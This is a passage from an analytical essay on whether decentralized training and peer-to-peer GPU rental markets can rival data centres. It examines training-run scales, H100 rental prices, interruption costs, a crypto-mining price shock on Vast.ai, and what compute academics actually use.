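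Teutonic-I, which appeared that summer, was much smaller, with 8.6 billion parameters. Its makers replaced joint training with a contest. Each miner took the current best model, trained it further on hardware and data of their choice, and submitted the result. A submission that predicted text measurably better became the new model to beat. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. In the published scores, Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on MMLU, 75.3% to 67.1%, with less than an eighth of the parameters.

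That score is hard to interpret because the developers haven't named the 12 datasets they used to judge the contest or said whether any of them contained test questions. Still, the contest is a clever way around slow links, since the miners exchange only finished models. But each improvement has to come from a machine that one miner controls, so this method can't produce a model too large for any single participant to train.

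A 110-billion-parameter successor existed by August, but only as random numbers awaiting training, according to greyAll, in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

Cruz's Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant, and Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind. But it processed only 1.1 billion tokens in two days before the team stopped it to save money, using 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one seven-hundredth of Covenant's total. It ran on 48 identical A100s, an older data-centre GPU, in five American data centres. The technical result is promising, since the GPUs trained about 65% as fast as they would have side by side, but Cruz leaves mixed hardware, untrusted participants and gaming cards for later work. Pluralis-8B, which finished in June, took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifteenth as much as Covenant. No completed run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have followed by December 2026.

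For comparison, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, uses a single cluster. In August 2026 it started training a 535-billion-parameter model, which uses 23 billion parameters for each token, on hardware donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, puts the planned training at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months on 11 racks of 72 GPUs each.

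So one donation was enough to plan a run nearly six times the size of Covenant. Per GPU, however, the two projects' speeds look surprisingly similar. Marin's plan implies about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and Covenant's published settings imply about 5 × 10¹⁴ on chips of the same generation. The two models differ in design, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Covenant mainly lacked GPUs. Because its nodes were data-centre servers, the slow links between them reduced its speed relatively little.

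### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active training network, the one that produced Covenant, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It estimated 3 × 10²⁰ for the largest data centres, which makes them about 300 times as fast.

The first number looks too high. With 20 peers, Covenant processed about 236 million tokens per 1,270-second round, which took 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which makes the gap closer to 4,000-fold. The lower speed also fits better with Epoch AI's claim about how far such networks could grow. The low end of that growth is 30-fold, and Folding@home's peak speed was about 30 times 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

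For completed training runs, Epoch AI estimated a gap of about 1,000-fold. It also found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs grew fivefold. If both rates continue, a gap of *G* closes when 20ᵗ = *G* × 5ᵗ, so

*t* = ln *G* ÷ ln 4.

For *G* = 1,000 this gives 5.0 years, slightly less than Epoch AI's figure of 5.5. The two kinds of training would reach the same scale at the end of 2030.

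The result depends heavily on the 20-fold annual growth rate, which partly reflects how small the first projects were. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record rose eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than growth at the frontier. Two record-holders are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold rate looks even less plausible given the months since then. At that rate, the record should have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, nearly ten times Covenant-72B's total.

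The size of the gap at the end of 2026 is uncertain too, because frontier labs seldom disclose how much compute they use. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1,000 times Covenant's compute. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest is now about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 10,000 times Covenant's compute.

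Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its models released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant is about 200-fold below that figure. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" of them.

| Gap today | Years to close if decentralized runs grow 20-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
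|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | never |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 | 10.0 | never |
| 10,000-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 | never |

In every row the frontier grows fivefold a year. A tenfold error in the gap shifts the date by less than two years in the first column, whereas halving the decentralized growth rate doubles the wait. Brukhman's claim that internet training is catching up with the data centres therefore depends almost entirely on a growth rate that the latest runs don't support.

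Growth also requires more machines. Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate the limit. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy enough AI chips for a gigawatt-scale data centre, which could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

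Neither comparison is very close. Folding@home gave each volunteer a separate piece of work, so its peak speed is a poor guide to the performance of machines that have to keep exchanging results. Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI models, so Bitcoin shows only how much people will invest when a network pays them well. A network on that scale would probably also consist of industrial sites rather than home PCs, as Bitcoin mining largely does.

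Taken at face value, the ceilings would halt growth before the forecast catch-up. They are about 50 and 5,000 times the size of current runs, so growth of 20-fold a year would reach them in 1.3 and 2.8 years, sooner than the five years needed to close a 1,000-fold gap. Epoch AI writes that the ceilings leave room for three to six more years of growth at the current pace. By the time a decentralized network matched Bitcoin's investment, the frontier would have advanced further.

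In December 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, or one every day and a half (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A network as large as Folding@home would take 100 days to complete one. The data centre could have repeated the Covenant-72B run in about an hour.

Epoch AI is nevertheless fairly optimistic about the engineering. It thinks existing methods could support much larger models and that decentralized projects may keep producing useful open models some way behind the frontier. It doubts whether enough people will contribute enough hardware. A company with several large sites linked by private fibre, such as Google, where DiLoCo originated, can use the same techniques with far fewer nodes and far less compression.

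### How many GPUs are really there

Estimates of what these markets could do often start from an advertised number of GPUs. Gensyn, a blockchain-based compute network, reported the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s on the day it launched in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz. An operator can reach such a number by counting cards that are switched off, already rented or too slow for most jobs. An operator that doesn't test the cards may also count some that don't exist.

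Pluralis published unusually detailed records of its 40-day run. It received 3.3 million requests to join, but from only 612 internet addresses, because machines that it turned away kept trying. It admitted 208 of them, and 330 nodes contributed at some point. About 61 were connected at any one time, and only this last figure describes how many outside machines were working together. The organizers had set a cap of 60, and many more tried to join. Covenant's headline count is "more than 70" participants, but only about 17 took part at a time.

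The same correction applies to the 60,000 gaming GPUs that Salad lists as active each day. If they were all RTX 4090s, they would equal 20,000 H100-equivalents, but most gamers have slower cards. If each were online for eight hours a day, about 6,700 H100-equivalents would be online at any moment. If customers had rented half of those, a new renter could choose from about 3,300, or less than 0.02% of the world's AI compute. The eight hours and the half are only illustrations. A buyer would need the real figures, which a count of daily active machines doesn't provide.

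### Work that can do without fast links

Premise 2 is much stronger where machines need to exchange little data, which now includes part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and developers train the model to favour what worked. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so separate machines can do it.

Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 nodes generated attempts using a slightly outdated copy of the model while other machines updated it. The scattered nodes used about four times as much compute as the machines doing the updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that much of the compute in very large future projects will go to this kind of work and to producing artificial training data. If so, scattered machines will be able to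 do a larger share of AI development. But even after showing that it could use scattered machines, Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a single location.

Ordinary inference is easier still. Akash has reported serving 1.7 billion tokens a day. OpenAI has reported about 15 billion a minute, and at that rate it would serve 21.6 trillion a day, about 12,700 times as many as Akash.

The two counts may not cover the same things. Companies can count users' input as well as the model's output, and a token from a small model counts the same as one from a model that needs a hundred times more computation. A market that rents out whole machines also can't count every token its renters produce, so Akash's count probably leaves out some of the inference on its providers' hardware. Even if these differences made the comparison wrong by a factor of 100, OpenAI would still be handling over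 100 times as many tokens.

Scattered GPUs could still do the work. To produce 15 billion tokens a minute, each of the million gaming cards would have to generate 250 a second. With an 8-billion-parameter model, which fits in a 4090's memory, that takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, less than 1% of the card's peak speed. Sending the text takes around 8 kilobits per second, a tiny fraction of a 60-megabit home connection. Although the million cards would need thousands of years to train DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way, they could match OpenAI's volume of text straight away, with a far weaker model than the ones OpenAI's customers pay for.

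At the same speed, Akash's entire reported volume would keep only about 80 gaming cards busy, or perhaps 800 if the models were ten times larger. For this kind of work, these markets seem to be short of customers rather than GPUs.

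## Whether a cheaper GPU-hour means cheaper work

The advocates' third premise is that peer-to-peer markets are cheaper once all costs are counted, which should attract customers to any spare GPUs. Price lists can't settle this because they show only asking prices, the rates that hosts and cloud companies advertise. The transaction price is what a renter agrees to pay, and the effective cost, as before, is the price of finished work. An H100 listed at $1.50 an hour has no transaction price if nobody rents it. A renter who pays $2 an hour and loses half the hours is paying $4 for each usable hour.

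### One chip, many prices

The H100 is the easiest chip to compare because every kind of seller offers it. Akash Network (2026), which has its own marketplace to promote, checked the hyperscalers' ordinary rates on 12 September. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the Vast.ai price and the price of an AWS Capacity Block, a batch of GPUs that a customer reserves and pays for in advance. The two market-wide figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

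| Seller and kind of price | Date (2026) | Dollars per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, cheapest offer | October | 1.49 |
| Neoclouds, average of completed rentals | 16 October | 2.74 |
| 34 providers, median advertised rate | 12–18 October | 3.53 |
| AWS, reserved Capacity Block | October | 5.97 |
| AWS, ordinary rate | 12 September | 6.88 |
| Azure, single GPU | 12 September | 6.98 |
| Azure, server with eight GPUs | 12 September | 12.29 |

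The first row is the single cheapest offer on Vast.ai, while the others are standard rates or averages. This uneven comparison makes Vast.ai look 75% cheaper than an AWS Capacity Block and 46% cheaper than a neocloud. Vast.ai's own guide, *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?*, likewise compares the company's cheapest available offer with rivals' published rates, such as $2.99 at RunPod.

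Typical offers on Vast.ai cost much more. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) recorded ten offers of the faster version of the H100 on 31 May. The cheapest was $1.47 an hour and the median was $4.18, which is higher than the October median across ordinary providers. The median offer probably overstates what renters pay, since bargains disappear quickly and overpriced machines stay listed. Vast.ai's figures for hosts' earnings may be a better guide. If hosts earn at least $2.15 an hour and renters pay a quarter more, H100 rentals start at about $2.69, five cents below the neocloud average.

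The lowest prices also tend to come with the least assurance. In July, *Vast.ai Pricing 2026* (2026), by the competitor Spheron, put an H100 on Vast.ai at about $0.90 an hour from an unverified host and $1.50 to $2.27 from a verified data centre. Some neoclouds were already in the verified range. gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026) listed the slower version of the chip at Hyperstack for $1.90 in June, and CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing* listed the faster version on Vast.ai from $1.92 in August.

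For H100s, then, the discount is large against the hyperscalers' list prices and small or absent against the neoclouds.

### Why price indices disagree

The two market-wide figures for H100 rental in mid-October differ by 29%. The lower one uses completed rentals and gives more weight to high-volume deals. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised prices, so an overpriced offer that nobody accepts counts as much as one that rents out a whole data centre.

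Contract length matters even more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent, publishes two price series for the H100. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the hourly price on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over the same months, the firm's composite index fell from $2.84 to $2.80.

The first series comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The second blends survey results with hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces, and gives hyperscalers the most weight, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Companies that rent out GPUs by the hour usually keep the same price for months, even when demand jumps and their machines fill up. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February onwards, so the steady index partly reflected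 prices at which nobody could get a chip.

Most spending on GPU rental goes to privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. The public offers on Vast.ai belong to the smaller, short-term part of the market.

Even an index built from a single marketplace can move when no host has changed a price. Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, sorted Vast.ai's asking prices into as many as six groups, by machine size and whether the machine was in a data centre, and took the median of the groups as the day's price. When Wong hid about a fifth of the quotes, mostly from the cheapest groups, the price was off by an average of 7.7 log points, or about 8%. A small change in a published index may therefore mean only that its makers missed some offers.

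### Whether the discount survived 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models, and to a shortage of memory chips that made new servers expensive. When its staff looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half the providers they asked had none left. AWS raised the price of its Capacity Blocks by about 15% in January and 20% in July, according to The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*. The two increases total about 38%, and AWS did not change its other GPU prices.

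By late November the rental market showed signs of turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX had cut its hourly rental price for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. New U.S. limits on renting chips to Chinese customers had also freed some capacity.

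Companies that compile rental indices reported a smaller change. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, quoted one of them, Ornn, as finding only one small dip in on-demand prices. Ornn's price for a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, was $8.92, still 40% higher than three months earlier. SemiAnalysis put the same chip at $6.62, up 20%.

A shortage should help peer-to-peer markets find customers, because people who can't get a GPU from a cloud company will look elsewhere. A shortage also lets hosts charge more. Basu found that prices for H100s and H200s on Vast.ai rose by about 15% in the spring.

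A clear discount remains on gaming cards. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a site that earns commission on rentals, listed a Vast.ai machine with four RTX 4090s for $1.82 an hour, or about $0.46 per card. Three 4090s make one H100-equivalent, so an H100-equivalent costs about $1.37 an hour, half the neocloud price of an H100 in October. The discount depends on finding a cheap offer. The median 4090 in Basu's data from 31 May cost $0.94 an hour, or $2.82 per H100-equivalent, which leaves no saving. The job also has to fit in 24 gigabytes of memory.

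### From hourly price to effective cost

A renter can put all this into one formula:

effective cost = hourly price ÷ (relative speed × kept share)

Relative speed is how fast the rented machine runs the renter's own job compared with a reference chip. The kept share is the fraction of paid time that produces work the renter keeps. Loading the model, restarting after a failure and repeating lost work all reduce it. If a three-hour job needs another half-hour of paid time for loading, the kept share is 3 ÷ 3.5, or 86%, and a renter paying $2 per GPU-hour pays $2.33 for each GPU-hour of kept work.

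Renters also pay for the time their GPUs sit idle. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimated in September 2026 that running an open-weight model on rented GPUs costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilization. A renter who keeps the same GPUs busy a tenth of the time pays $1.20 to $3.50 per million. Someone who uses a model occasionally may spend less by buying tokens from a company that can keep its GPUs busy with other customers' requests.

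Interruptions matter most on long jobs. A program can protect itself by saving its progress at intervals, but each save takes time. Let *S* be the time a save takes, *T* the time between saves, *R* the time to restart and *M* the average time between interruptions. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work. The share of time lost is roughly

*S*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*.

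Frequent saves increase the first term and rare saves increase the second. Their sum is smallest when

*T* = √(2*SM*),

a rule that John Young published in 1974.

A hypothetical renter pays $2 an hour for each machine. Each machine is interrupted once every 24 hours (1,440 minutes) on average, a save takes 3 minutes, and a restart takes 30. For a single machine, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 3 × 1,440), or about 93 minutes. Saving then takes 3.2% of the time, repeating lost work another 3.2%, and restarting 2.1%. That leaves about 91% of the time for useful work, so the renter pays $2.19 per useful hour.

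If the job needs sixteen such machines running together, all of them stop whenever one does. Interruptions then come sixteen times as often, once every 90 minutes, and the best interval between saves shrinks to 23 minutes. Saves and repeated work each take 12.9% of the time, and restarts take 33.3%. That leaves about 41% for useful work, so a useful hour on each machine costs about $4.90, not counting any delay from slow links between the machines.

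Young's formula is a first-order approximation, which works well when interruptions are rare compared with the time needed to save and restart. At one every 90 minutes they aren't rare. The simple sum charges the full cost of every interruption, including those that strike during a restart, when there is less to lose. If interruptions arrive at random and can strike at any moment, the kept share is

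*T* ÷ [*M* × e^(*R*/*M*) × (e^((*T*+*S*)/*M*) − 1)].

With this formula, sixteen machines keep about 55% of their time and a useful hour costs $3.66. The single machine hardly changes.

| Interruptions per machine | Machines running together | Kept share, simple sum | Cost per useful hour | Kept share, fuller formula | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1 | 91% | $2.19 | 92% | $2.18 |
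| One a day | 16 | 41% | $4.90 | 55% | $3.66 |
| One every four days | 1 | 96% | $2.08 | 96% | $2.08 |
| One every four days | 16 | 79% | $2.54 | 81% | $2.48 |

At $2 an hour, at least 73% of a renter's GPU time has to produce useful work for the rental to be cheaper than a neocloud that charges $2.74 and never fails. Because real neoclouds do fail, the true threshold is somewhat lower. A single machine that fails daily exceeds it easily. Sixteen such machines working on one job fall short under either formula, but sixteen working on separate jobs each do useful work about 91% of the time, because one failure doesn't stop the other fifteen.

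The four-day rows come from the Pluralis training run, which had about 61 machines at a time and 607 departures in 40 days, so each machine left about once every four days on average. This is an imperfect guide to rentals because many of the machines were probably servers, and their owners hadn't promised a paying customer to keep them running until a certain date. Interruption rates on Vast.ai or Salad could be higher or lower, and a renter would need to know the rate for each type of host before putting much trust in a low hourly price.

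Renters can also accept more interruptions in return for a lower price. CostBench puts Vast.ai's interruptible rentals at half the standard rate or less. At half the rate, they are the better deal if each rented hour yields more than half as much usable time as an hour on a standard rental. But higher bids interrupt these rentals, so interruptions should become more common during a shortage.

For inference, an interruption usually does little harm, since another machine can answer the same request. Lin and Zhang give the example of three home computers, each assumed to be available 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But they point out that failures often aren't independent. A power cut can shut down every host in a neighbourhood, and gamers in the same time zone all want their cards back in the evening.

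Independent ratings of GPU clouds show that a high price does not guarantee good service. For its ClusterMAX ranking, SemiAnalysis interviews users and sets out what it expects of providers, including monitoring and health checks that can catch a faulty GPU. It awarded medals to 37 clouds. CoreWeave was the only one in the top tier, Platinum, and the only cloud that consistently commanded premium prices. Nebius, Oracle and Azure led the Gold tier, while AWS was in Silver despite charging far more than a typical neocloud. A careful renter should therefore compare Vast.ai with a well-run neocloud rather than with AWS.

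The renter's own time can easily outweigh the rest. In the single-machine example, the saving over the neocloud is $0.55 per useful hour. If an engineer whose time costs $40 an hour spends one extra hour on an unreliable host, the renter loses the saving on 73 useful GPU-hours. A student with spare time and little money may gladly accept that trade.

### Selling to the highest bidder

The premise also depends on low prices lasting. In spring 2026, a cryptocurrency called Pearl gave many people a new reason to rent cheap GPUs, and Basu studied what happened to prices on Vast.ai.

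Pearl pays miners in a digital token, PRL, for multiplying large grids of numbers. AI models do the same kind of arithmetic, and Pearl's promoters claimed that mining would also perform useful AI work. But the system checks only that the multiplication is correct, so miners can use random numbers. Basu wrote a mining program that used random numbers, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Basu also searched the most popular mining program for text associated with AI inference and found none.

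Basu examined 8,012 machines in that pool, which supplied about a fifth of Pearl's computing power. Judging by their speed, most had gaming cards and only 3.6% had data-centre chips of the H100 class or better. All could have run AI models. Basu estimated that the whole network used the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s and did no useful AI work. The search for text could have missed disguised inference code, but the machines' low memory use also suggested that no large model was loaded.

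For the effect on renters, Basu used Vast.ai's public price history to compare the market before and after Pearl's arrival.

| Card | Hourly price before | Hourly price after | Share of cards rented, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $0.05 | $0.09 | 56% → 92% |
| RTX 3080 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 49% → 95% |
| RTX 3090 | $0.15 | $0.20 | 60% → 97% |
| RTX A4000 | $0.09 | $0.12 | 47% → 87% |
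| RTX 4090 | $0.34 | $0.51 | 64% → 97% |

Across budget cards as a whole, the share rented rose from about 57% to 94% and prices rose 38%. Rents were rising elsewhere too, so Basu used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. The comparison group was H100s and H200s, which miners used much less. Their prices rose about 15%, leaving

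38 − 15 = 23 percentage points

that Basu attributes to Pearl.

The estimate assumes that without Pearl, the prices of budget cards and data-centre chips would have risen by the same percentage. Basu supports this by noting that prices had been stable for six months beforehand, which helps but doesn't prove it. If, for example, new open-weight models had suddenly made gaming cards more useful for inference, the estimate would wrongly include the resulting price increase in Pearl's effect. The estimate could also be too low. Some miners used H100s, and renters who lost out on cheap cards may have moved up to better ones. Both would have raised prices in the comparison group.

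Basu gives two different periods for the 38% rise. One is the two weeks after a popular mining program came out on 15 May, and the other is the whole period since Pearl's launch in March. For the RTX 3090 alone, Basu's table of prices before and after Pearl shows a 31% rise, but Basu also reports a 90% rise, from $0.145 to $0.276, in the last two weeks of May. Still, prices had been flat for six months and rose within days of the program's release. This is good evidence that Pearl raised prices, though the exact figure of 23 points is less certain.

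Basu also writes that mining displaced research, but the numbers don't establish this. Of roughly 2,000 budget machines on Vast.ai, the number rented rose from about 1,140 (57%) to 1,880 (94%). Basu attributes the whole increase of 740 to miners, which implies that everybody else was still renting about 1,140. Those other renters were paying more, though, and the number of free machines had fallen from about 860 to 120. In Basu's example, a researcher who uses 100 GPU-hours a month pays $21 instead of $15.

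Basu puts the total extra cost at $600,000 a year. This is 2,000 machines × $0.15 × 23% × 8,760 hours, so it assumes that every machine is rented all year and that the effect never fades. Basu calls the sum a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that benefits nobody, but most of it is money that renters pay to hosts. The waste is the electricity and machine time used to multiply random numbers.

In an open market, GPUs go to whoever pays most, and miners can pay up to what a card earns without losing money. When the PRL token peaked at $1.70 on 28 May, an RTX 3090 could mine about $0.44 of it an hour, almost three times the card's old rent. By June the token had fallen to $0.76, and the same card earned about $0.20 an hour, roughly what it then cost to rent. These estimates may be too high, since Basu spent about $5.70 on a test with RTX 3090s and received 1.25 PRL, worth $0.95 at the June price.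 But miners who expect the token to rise may rent GPUs even at a loss.

Hosts can also leave for a higher bidder. Basu describes a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI inference service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day.

Defenders of these markets could reply that high prices also attract new hosts. People have millions of gaming cards at home, and a jump from $0.15 to $0.28 an hour could persuade some of them to list one. Over months, that could bring prices back down, but Basu's data end too soon to show it. A researcher with a June deadline and a fixed grant would still have had to pay the miners' price. Basu suggests that marketplaces could give research jobs priority instead of always renting to the highest bidder.

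### When an idle GPU pays

Even at a low price, hosts have to earn enough to make renting out their GPUs worthwhile. The usual argument is that the owner has already bought the card, so anything above the cost of electricity is profit. Lin and Zhang did this calculation for BeeNet, an early version of the inference market they propose. BeeNet pays hosts by the token. It charges customers $0.08 per million output tokens and passes on 70%, or $0.056, to the host.

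Lin and Zhang assume a card that draws 350 watts and electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 2.8 cents an hour. The electricity cost per token then depends on how many requests the card handles together in a batch. With batching, a card produces far more tokens per hour because it reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them for every request in the batch.

| Tokens per second | Host's revenue per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens | Host's profit per hour |
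|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one request at a time) | $0.056 | $0.078 | −$0.01 |
| 400 | $0.056 | $0.019 | $0.05 |
| 1,600 | $0.056 | $0.005 | $0.29 |

A host answering one request at a time loses money. A host breaks even at about 140 tokens a second, or about 520 if electricity costs $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, which many households pay. An idle card is therefore profitable only if the market can send it enough simultaneous requests, which is difficult for a market short of customers.

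A host who rents by the hour avoids this problem, since the renter pays the same however well the card is used. On 3 December the cheapest RTX 3090 on Vast.ai cost $0.17 an hour. The host's share would be about $0.14, or $0.11 after electricity at Lin and Zhang's price. At that price, a gamer who rented out the card for eight hours every night would make about $26 a month. If electricity cost $0.30 per kWh, the gamer would make about $7. Few people would put up with a noisy computer in the bedroom for $7 a month, so the hosts who stay are likely to be those with cheap power and many cards.

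Price changes in 2026 also hurt hosts who are paid by the token. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reported on 30 November that GPU rents had risen while token prices had fallen, and attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A host on a market like BeeNet has to compete with those falling prices, whereas renting out the same card by the hour leaves that problem to the renter.

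## What academics and start-ups gain

A low GPU price helps a university or a start-up only if it leads to work that wouldn't otherwise get done. The advocates' fourth premise is that people shut out of AI can use these markets to get what they lack, so it should be judged by what renting allows them to do. Renting a card gives access to a student who uses it to fine-tune a first model, but it only saves a day for a professor who could have waited for the university's cluster.

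### From running a model to training one

AI tasks form a rough ladder, and the hardware they need grows enormously towards the top.

| Task | Hardware it needs | Is a peer-to-peer market enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 8 billion parameters | One gaming card with 24 gigabytes | Yes |
| Running a model with 70 billion parameters | Two H100s, or eight gaming cards in one machine | Yes |
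| Fine-tuning a model of modest size | One to eight GPUs in one machine | Yes |
| Interpretability research | About the same as running the model, for longer | Yes, unless the model is too large for one machine |
| Training an image model with 206 million parameters | One gaming card for a week | Yes |
| Training a language model with 2 billion parameters | 24 to 96 linked gaming cards for 18 days | Only if one host has them all |
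| Training at the frontier | 100,000 H100s for about five months | No |

The first two rows assume two bytes per parameter, so the models take up 16 and 140 gigabytes. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A university with 1,100 H100s would need 36 years to do that much computation.

Even research that only runs existing models can take a lot of GPU time. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), a study of the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, used about 14,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of gaming cards and data-centre GPUs. Each answer is an independent job, so a researcher could spread the work over many hosts. If all the cards were RTX 4090s rented at December's price of $0.46 an hour, the bill would be about $6,400.

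The total GPU-hours of a fine-tuning project can also overstate how many GPUs it needs at once. Reproducing the experiments in *Follow the Winners* (2026), which tested a way of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, takes about 6,000 GPU-hours, but most of that comes from some fifty separate runs, each lasting two or three days on one to four GPUs. There are so many runs because researchers repeat an experiment with different random starting points to check that the result wasn't luck. A renter could put each run on a different host. The paper estimates the cost at $25,000 to $35,000 at ordinary cloud rates. At $2.74 an hour, the average neocloud price of an H100 in October, it would be about $16,400. Neither figure includes the cost of developing or debugging the method.

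Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations to find out what they represent. It needs open weights, since a commercial chatbot returns only its answers. *FADE* (2025), which assesses descriptions of the features inside a model, used 4,920 GPU-hours on eight A100s to find the text that activated each feature most strongly. The paper puts the cost at $4,920, based on $1 per GPU-hour, and reports that the cheapest A100s rented for $0.67 an hour.

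The markets begin to fall short when it comes to training from scratch. In *Asuka-FM*, Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on one RTX 4090 in about 161 hours. They put the cost at under $55, based on the $0.33 an hour charged by RunPod's Community Cloud, which rents out machines owned by outside hosts. They saved a great deal by reusing a text encoder and an image compressor that other companies had trained.

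Training a small language model takes much more compute. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained one with 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900, using 22,514 GPU-hours on RTX 5090s at about $0.31 an hour. Vast.ai's figures for hosts' earnings imply that renters pay $0.38 to $0.75 an hour for the same card, so the run would cost them between $8,600 and $16,900. Many labs could afford that, but the cards have to exchange data constantly. Luo and colleagues used 24 linked cards and later 96, and an investment firm helped by providing computing resources. One host's machine with eight cards would take 117 days to supply the same number of GPU-hours.

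These projects show what peer-to-peer markets could support, but not how many academics use them, and papers rarely give enough detail to tell. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16.5% of 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models gave even the number of GPUs. In one individual case, Wan, who was learning by replicating a paper's experiments, opened accounts with Vast.ai and the neocloud Lambda on the recommendation of ARENA, an AI safety course. On a laptop, even a shortened list of 21 training runs, at 11 hours each, would have taken more than nine days.

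### What researchers already have

Most academics work with a handful of GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the usual range was one to eight. The sample was small and recruited through social media and academic chat groups, but later, larger studies found similar numbers. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and most of the 229 lead authors they surveyed had used between one and eight.

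The most recent figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that stated a number, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and 11.7% used nine or more. About half used three to eight, which fit in a single server, so one host can supply as many GPUs as most published projects use.

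But researchers choose projects to suit the GPUs they have, so these counts are weak evidence of what they would do with more. Two-thirds of the academics in the 2024 survey rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and most wanted to run more expensive experiments. Published counts are also often too low. Of the 140 papers that Hao and colleagues could compare with the authors' own accounts, 46% reported fewer GPUs than the authors had used.

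Access is also uneven. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 6.6% of respondents had access to 85.6% of the GPUs counted. Yet people with few GPUs do research that others value. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all computing power but only 27% to 32% of citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. This supports the case for modest access, though the data can't include papers that were never written because researchers lacked GPUs.

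Renting could greatly shorten training for some of these researchers. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on different hardware. Training would take 370 days on one RTX 3090 and four days on a server with eight H100s. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting that server for four days would cost about $2,100. A professor at an American liberal arts college told them that the college had no cluster, only a desktop with four RTX 3090s, on which training would take 77 days.

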